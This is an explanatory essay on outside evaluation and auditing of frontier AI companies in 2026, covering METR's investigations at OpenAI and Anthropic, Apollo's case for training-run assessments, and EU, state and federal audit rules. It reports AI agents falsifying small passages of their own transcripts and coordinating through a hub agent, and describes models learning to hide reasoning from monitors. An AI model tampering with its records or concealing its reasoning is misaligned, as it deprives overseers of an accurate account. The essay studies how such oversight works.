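The return visits made a large difference. After the first visit, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and they went back to resolve these and run more experiments. In their second report, they told OpenAI that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts for the third visit. They did not learn until then that a term they had taken for a phase of a joint project was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the activity. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced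 back to it. If the investigators had stopped after two days, they might have published a mistaken account of how the agents had organised themselves.

In the end they had the main collection of messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

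The agents had researched ways to change the record of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Evaluators, both in-house and outside, rely on transcripts to learn what a model did. All the tampering METR saw was small in scale, but it means that evaluators can no longer assume a transcript is accurate.

The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI was investigating the attack and planning to prevent another. OpenAI published its own report, which METR did not see beforehand or check. Outsiders therefore got an independent account of what the agents had done, but not of whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

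OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI. It stood by its conclusions and said that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing else that was important to those conclusions. But METR admitted that it knew throughout that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this had affected its decisions about drafting and redaction.

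In-house staff would have had trouble doing this job credibly even with unlimited skill and time. The accident happened in the company's own testing, so they would have been reporting on their colleagues' work or their own.

### Anthropic's invitation

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and said Anthropic would do so whatever others did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models.

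Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give METR this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators could instead look at the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic said they would need expertise in assessing frontier models and would have to be independent, so they couldn't own shares in the company they were evaluating. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

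Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

### "Around twice the rate"

METR had already begun its main investigation at Anthropic in August, looking at how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

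They published the result on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower, because it covers only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result.

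The best public evidence for the estimate is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR compared how fast the index scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
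| Alternative ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not a surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or of statistical assumptions, which is why the second row is wider. The 1.4 in the third row could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later period look faster.

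Inside access improved the estimate because Anthropic shared scores for models it hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. He also notes that they make it untenable to argue that there was one jump, when Mythos appeared, and no lasting change in speed. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

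But METR worked from Anthropic's records and did not test those models itself, nor had it asked to. Anthropic's staff ran the tests, and METR analysed and interpreted the results. If Anthropic had made a mistake in running a benchmark, METR would have had to find it in the records or by asking the right person, because it couldn't rerun the test.

METR also estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about it. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried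 far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal Slack polls, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which fits its earlier criticism of Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees. The gap between 12 and 2 shows why a company can't estimate its progress by asking people how productive they feel. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week but still wait as long as before for the training run, or get a result that isn't worth keeping.

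### Three versions of August

In August, while METR was starting its work, Anthropic published a new risk report on the same question. METR also received a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of both with METR's reading of them.

| Version | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
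| Anthropic's private report | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's reading of the private report | One leading indicator implied 1.97, so "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two" |

Anthropic's public sentence accurately reflected its best guess. Its estimate was 1.97, and it thought the true figure was probably below 2. But the sentence would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.3. Readers couldn't tell that the estimate was within 2% of the number Anthropic said it hadn't reached, or that the company thought it might already have passed that number. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast.

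METR could notice this only because it had both the private estimate and the public report. An evaluator who reads only what a company publishes can find weak arguments, as METR and Stein-Perlman had done, but cannot tell that a private estimate is more alarming than the public wording.

METR's November figure doesn't by itself show that Anthropic's August sentence was wrong. METR estimated how much faster the models were improving in October for any reason, while Anthropic's sentence was about the effect of AI alone, as of August. Roughly compared, if progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. This is under 2, but METR's estimates of the doubling and the 80% are uncertain enough to allow a higher figure.

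The dispute mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has greatly accelerated AI research, which Anthropic had updated since its previous risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' findings on the acceleration and said, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

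On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects one. Anthropic said it based its decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It could therefore accept that the threshold applied without withdrawing what it had written in August.

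The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic did not give that as its reason. The company also had new internal models by then and might have reached the same view alone. Investors who read the filing in November got a plainer statement than readers of the August risk report had, and by then they could compare it with an outside assessment.

### A conclusion without its evidence

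METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes the index and the reasoning about it. It states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but couldn't discuss, including important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

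According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. That may be the most important claim in the assessment for anyone trying to plan ahead, but the analysis behind it is among the material kept secret from readers.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason for anyone who thinks AI progress is already dangerously fast. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same reason and hide the same details, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who was by then its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and told readers that they would have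 to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". She described this as a trade-off that Anthropic was continuing to assess, and added that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

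Anthropic's agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because although companies usually have an interest in denying worrying findings, Anthropic also had reasons to accept this one. Rapid progress appeals to investors, and Amodei had been arguing in public that AI was accelerating.

A large number of redactions doesn't mean that a company is being unusually secretive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, covered another part of the August report under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had also seen much less.

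| METR project in 2026 | Main evidence | The company's control | What METR left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and private information from four companies | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently | Some supporting details |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages | Redact non-public information | Most direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and some numbers |
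| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Counting redactions would make a shallow review look more open than a deep one, because an evaluator who sees no confidential information has nothing to redact. It is more useful to know whether the conclusion depends on the redacted material, and METR had secured the right to disclose this for the November assessment. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted text could also check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public.

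### Looking at how a model was trained

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that external evaluators should examine the later stages of a model's training. They would look at versions of the model saved during training, the data and rewards used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

The argument is that a scheming model could escape detection in its final form only if it was careful enough never to misbehave visibly when people could catch it, and its reasoning was too obscure for anyone to work out what it would do in other circumstances. A model that meets both conditions by the end of training may not have met them halfway through. An earlier version might still have written its intentions down, and later training might have taught it to stop. Apollo was very uncertain about this but thought it likely enough to justify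 examining earlier versions.

Developers already monitor their own training runs, and Apollo conceded that they have "substantially more context and expertise" for this than an outsider could feasibly build up. It also doubted that outsiders could get access by offering to help with debugging. Developers have a strong incentive to find problems that make their products worse, and they are better placed than outsiders to find them.

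Apollo first argues that a rushed in-house team has little commercial reason to search for problems that don't make the product worse. A model that hides its goals well, for example, may be a perfectly good product. Apollo also repeats two of its arguments from 2023, that outsiders are more credible and that they can learn from several companies' models. It claims expertise in model scheming, not model training, and would need more than one developer to cooperate to build that expertise.

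Apollo proposes three kinds of access, which different evaluators might handle.

1. Tests of intermediate versions. The developer can run the outsider's tests itself and return the results, or let the outsider question the saved models directly. Apollo prefers direct access because the evaluator can follow up on anything strange.
2. Inspection of training data. To limit the exposure of secrets, a pilot could use an old training run, or only the data from between two saved versions that behave very differently. The outsider could also write instructions for an AI grader, have the developer run it over the data, and see only the scores.
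3. Review of decisions. The developer keeps a log of what it noticed during training and what it changed in response, and shows a version of it to the evaluator.

The last proposal addresses a danger that is easy to miss because each step can be reasonable. Staff see something worrying in a model's written reasoning and add training examples to correct it. Usually this removes the problem, but sometimes it only teaches the model not to write the thought down. If each correction has an independent 10% chance of doing this, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of ten corrections has hidden a problem instead of solving it. The final model's reasoning would look clean in any test, and only someone who knew about the corrections would have reason to doubt it.

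Something similar happened in METR's 2025 review, when a precise question about training led Anthropic to recheck and revise its account. A log would let evaluators ask such questions routinely.

Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows which kinds of correction are acceptable. It also says that developers won't share their most valuable secrets until outsiders have a proven method, which outsiders can't develop without those secrets. It distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that a person can reveal in a sentence, such as a detail of an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers, but for the rest it has to rely on the evaluator's promise of confidentiality.

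METR has had to give developers similar assurances. It has six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it under codenames (METR, 2026). METR also reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. Strict secrecy protects the developers, but it means fewer colleagues can check a conclusion before METR publishes it.

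Apollo would gain from these assessments, since it plans to carry them out itself. But its strongest argument holds no matter who does them. By the time most outside testers see a model, the developer's staff may have spent months correcting whatever looked wrong, and the testers have no record of it.

### Does closeness cost independence?

An evaluator's ties to the company matter more when readers can't see the evidence and have to trust the evaluator who did. Gyges thinks METR's ties are disqualifying. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic. METR also has only about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic can end the arrangement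 whenever it likes. Gyges rejects Amodei's comparison with bank regulators because a bank can't end its regulator's oversight.

The comparison with bank supervisors is poor because METR cannot order companies to do anything. The evidence on whether METR's ties have changed its findings is mixed.

Personal connections are easy to find in such a small field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed the conflict and had a colleague who did not share it review that person's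 work.

METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. It also can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees. Readers who know about a conflict can discount a finding, but they can't tell from the disclosure how much to discount it.

METR's conclusions look independent. It said publicly that Anthropic could have described its progress more informatively, might already have crossed its own threshold, and had hidden most of the important evidence. It also noted that criticising the redactions might affect its future access. However, Anthropic said it broadly agreed with the main findings, so they are weaker evidence of METR's independence than a finding Anthropic strongly disputed would be.

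METR's own admissions about the Frontier Risk Report and the OpenAI investigation are the clearest signs of influence, and they concern what it wrote more than what it concluded. METR deserves some credit for disclosing the pressure, because it would have looked more independent if it had kept quiet.

A distant evaluator avoids some of this but sees less. Suppose a distant evaluator whom everyone trusts wrongly reports low risk in 30% of the cases where the risk is really high. An embedded evaluator makes that mistake 10% of the time if it is impartial and 50% of the time if its ties have compromised it. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that it is compromised should expect it to be wrong in 18% of these cases (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%), still well below 30%. The two evaluators are equally reliable only when the reader puts that chance at 50%. These numbers are invented, and Gyges might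 well choose worse ones for METR, but an embedded evaluator's ties have to distort its judgment a lot before a reader is better off with a distant evaluator who saw little.

A company can stop an embedded evaluator from investigating a question. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could tell the public that this had happened, but it couldn't make Anthropic answer.

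## 2025 to 2028: from voluntary access to required audits

Because METR worked by agreement, it could not demand the answer about computing power that an auditor with legal backing could have insisted on. Apollo assumed in 2023 that regulation would eventually require external audits. By December 2026, one American state had passed a law requiring them from 2028. The European Union has a code that calls for external testing, with exceptions, while California and New York still let developers do all the checking themselves.

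### What "appropriate" access means in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

A signatory must have independent external evaluators test a model for serious risks, in addition to running its own tests, with two exceptions. It can skip the external tests if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip them if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

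Both exceptions leave a lot to the developer's judgement. The first relies mainly on the developer's own tests to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, a weakness it shares with the Frontier Model Forum's advice on when to bring in outsiders. The second excuses developers who look for an evaluator and can't find one. That is reasonable while evaluators are so scarce, but it gives developers no reason to want more of them.

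The Code calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the Code doesn't specify what evaluators should get in practice. They propose a level of access for each meaning.

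| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Meaning in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read the output | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

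Grey-box access can save thousands of queries. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). An evaluator who can read the probability the model assigns to each piece of text can calculate the chance of that answer directly, if it is short. This works much less well for a long hacking task, where the model can succeed in many different ways. White-box access would have let ARC fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, which its own threshold called for.

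In January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues published their framework, external evaluators often had only black-box access, limited information that they often couldn't verify, and just days to work. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the top of the framework's range, an evaluator has more than 20 business days, enough to design tests for a particular model, debug them and run them again.

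Evaluators need information as much as time to check a claim. An outsider can tell what a published score means if they know whether the in-house team tested a fine-tuned version and how it sampled the answers. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it, because otherwise nobody can repeat the test.

Deeper access creates risks and extra work for developers. Outsiders can work out details of a model's architecture from its output probabilities, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry what it learns from one to another. The developer also has to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically, and a single staff contact for the evaluator. They add that the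 benefits might outweigh the drawbacks, since developers already volunteer for assessments that no law requires. This is a weak argument for deeper access, because developers have mostly volunteered to give shallow access.

Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the Code based on their own reading of it. If they are right, a developer can comply with the Code for a minor update by giving outsiders roughly the access they had before the Code existed.

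### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require disclosure. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, and California's also requires them to publish a summary of their risk assessments for each new model, including how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. Neither state requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

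Illinois requires independent audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley called the audit requirement a significant change from self-reported compliance. It applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

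The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how this would work. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted text of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can make the auditor read it on site and restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, and the reasons for any material deviation;
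- how good its internal controls are, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power;
- what the auditor examined, how, and with what conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that under the signed law, the auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements. The auditor doesn't have to test any models. The act requires a framework to explain how the developer sets and assesses its capability thresholds, but the developer chooses the thresholds. For the 322 virology questions that OpenAI gave to Astra, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI ran them all, scored them as described and applied the safeguards it had promised. The auditor would not have to ask whether 31% was a sensible threshold or whether the questions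 measured the right skill.

This kind of audit could still find problems that a model test can't. Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and nobody would have discovered that by questioning the public model. An auditor examining internal controls might have, if it had checked where the filters were running.

The auditor could also compare a developer's private and public wording, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. The section of the bill that the auditor checks bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" might not break that ban, though, because the bill exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

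Redaction remains a problem because the developer can remove trade secrets and anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the kind of material removed and explains why. Under the Senate's text, even the attorney general gets a redacted report on request. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters may have expected the state to obtain one somehow.

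At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that hears from all of these. The accord is not legally binding, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

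| Text | Status in December 2026 | Must an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Yes, by testing the model, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, but the developer must say how far outsiders were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Yes, by auditing compliance every year |
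| White House Accord | Voluntary | Yes, by assessing whether the controls work |

California and New York law accept in-house evaluation as sufficient, but Illinois law does not, and neither does the EU Code for most new frontier models. The Code requires an outside evaluator to test the model, while Illinois requires an outsider to check the company. A developer that operates in both Illinois and the EU may face both requirements, but neither text requires one evaluator to do both and report whether the findings agree.

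### What an audit could establish

Brundage and colleagues call for frontier AI auditing, which they define as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold.

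In such an audit, the auditors would first set the scope and the level of confidence they aim to provide. They would then interview staff and study things such as the model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power and the records of the company's decisions. They could define their own measures of success instead of accepting the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

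The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how strong a conclusion an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company. At AAL-4, the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

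Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level of existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons.

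METR's work inside Anthropic later in 2026 had some features of AAL-2, since METR saw internal data, but it still depended on Anthropic's own test results and continued consent. Only an AAL-4 audit could have ruled out deception. A law that requires an audit by a certain date can't make the highest levels feasible by then.

An audit also goes out of date quickly. Illinois asks for one audit a year, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fable in June and Opus 5 in July, so an annual report could easily describe models that few people still use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption stops being true. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, at regular intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing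 systems continuously.

Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for how frontier AI companies should work with outside assessors as nascent. People in the field therefore have about a year to agree on what the first Illinois auditors should do.

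### Choosing and paying the auditor

Under the Illinois bill, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest kind of corruption, but a developer can still get a lenient audit without corrupting the auditor.

Suppose ten honest auditors differ only in strictness, and their chances of reporting a particular weakness run from 50% to 95% in steps of five points. The weakness has a 72.5% chance of appearing in the report if a regulator assigns an auditor at random, but only a 50% chance if the developer picks the most lenient one, even though nobody has lied or taken a bribe. The fee for this year's audit doesn't depend on what the auditor finds, but the Senate's text doesn't stop the developer from hiring someone else next year.

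The bill's definitions also don't explain whether METR's free model credits or Apollo's sales of monitoring products would count under the rule on financial interests. A strict interpretation would exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, when few groups know how to do the work, while a loose one would let a developer hire an auditor that depends on it in other ways.

Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also propose that governments create an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that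 make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For instance, a regulator could charge every developer a fee, then choose and pay the auditors itself, which would also achieve what Apollo asked for in 2023.

Governments could do the assessments themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework requiring developers to submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, before release. It suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry. A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure the UK institute felt to stay on good terms with developers. But government evaluators answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons to favour or punish a company.

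### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been moving towards compulsory outside testing for months. In June 2026 he argued that a presidential executive order on AI should go further and require tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's framework from that time, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have each developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its evaluations and risk reports. METR had already done this kind of review for Anthropic.

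In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI can improve itself without people, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a company from releasing a model, using it internally or training it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that every frontier developer would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.

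This would go well beyond Illinois, because outsiders would test the models as well as audit the company, and a bad result could stop a release. A company also couldn't remove its embedded evaluators for asking awkward questions. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

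David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, often by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. In September, Sacks had argued that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt describes in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

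The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices and a law requiring them would cost it little and its rivals more. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, a serious risk for a company that had to withdraw its most powerful ones in June. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois could spare small companies the cost. Sacks is right that Anthropic could invite evaluators in without anyone's permission, and it did. Amodei wants a law because Anthropic can't make Google or xAI do the same.

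The details of a plan like this are more open to capture. Developers could write the testing standards, choose their own auditors or supply most of the auditors' staff, whether they had asked for the law or openly opposed it.

### Do evaluations get in the way of regulation?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think external evaluation has done harm. They argue that testing a model achieves little unless somebody is required to act on a bad result. Without that requirement, they say, developers get free testing, funded by charities and taxpayers, and can advertise that independent experts have examined their models. Talented people who might have campaigned for laws write tests instead, and officials may relax if evaluators report that a model can't yet do something terrible.

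The campaigners also object that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because developers can carry on until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. They say that when leading experts warn of human extinction, a developer should have to show that its work is safe, and evaluators admit that they can't certify any model as safe.

Defenders of evaluation reply that a law needs a means of enforcement, and that legislators are more likely to require tests that already exist. They compare AI with medicines. American drug companies now have to show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it, but Congress built that system over decades, partly in response to disasters.

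The record up to December 2026 supports some of each side's case. Relevant laws now exist. The Illinois requirement also depends on the field that evaluators built, because an auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Without such people, nobody could meet the requirement, and the EU's exception for a failed search would apply to everyone.

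But the campaigners are right that external evaluators' findings rarely have legal consequences. None of the three state laws makes a release depend on those findings. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model. In the United States, the export controls that Anthropic faced in June 2026 followed a warning from another company's chief executive, not a report from an external evaluator.

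It is harder to show that evaluations have displaced regulation. Anthropic has worked with external evaluators more closely than most developers, and its chief executive is asking for a law that would let the government block its models. If developers saw evaluation mainly as a way to avoid regulation, he would more likely have said that the existing arrangements were enough. The White House Accord fits the objection better, because companies promised external audits in it and President Trump, who signed it with them, opposes new rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nobody can know whether Trump would have supported a law if the companies had been unable to offer audits.

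The burden of proof can depend on what happens when the evaluator misses its deadline. Under the proposed framework for CAISI, the agency couldn't block a release, and a developer could release its model if the agency missed its deadline. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation occupies the whole testing team for three weeks, and two developers submit models on the same day. The team would finish the second evaluation on day 42, when that developer could already have been selling its model for 12 days. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If developers had to wait for the result, a staff shortage would delay their releases, giving them a reason to support a bigger budget for the agency.

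Congress had passed nothing comparable by the start of December 2026. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. He said a bipartisan majority large enough to override it was possible but unlikely.

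At least in the Senate's text, the Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent third-party audits that are at least about as strict. This prevents a weaker federal standard from replacing the state's audits, but Congress could still pass a law that overrides the act altogether.
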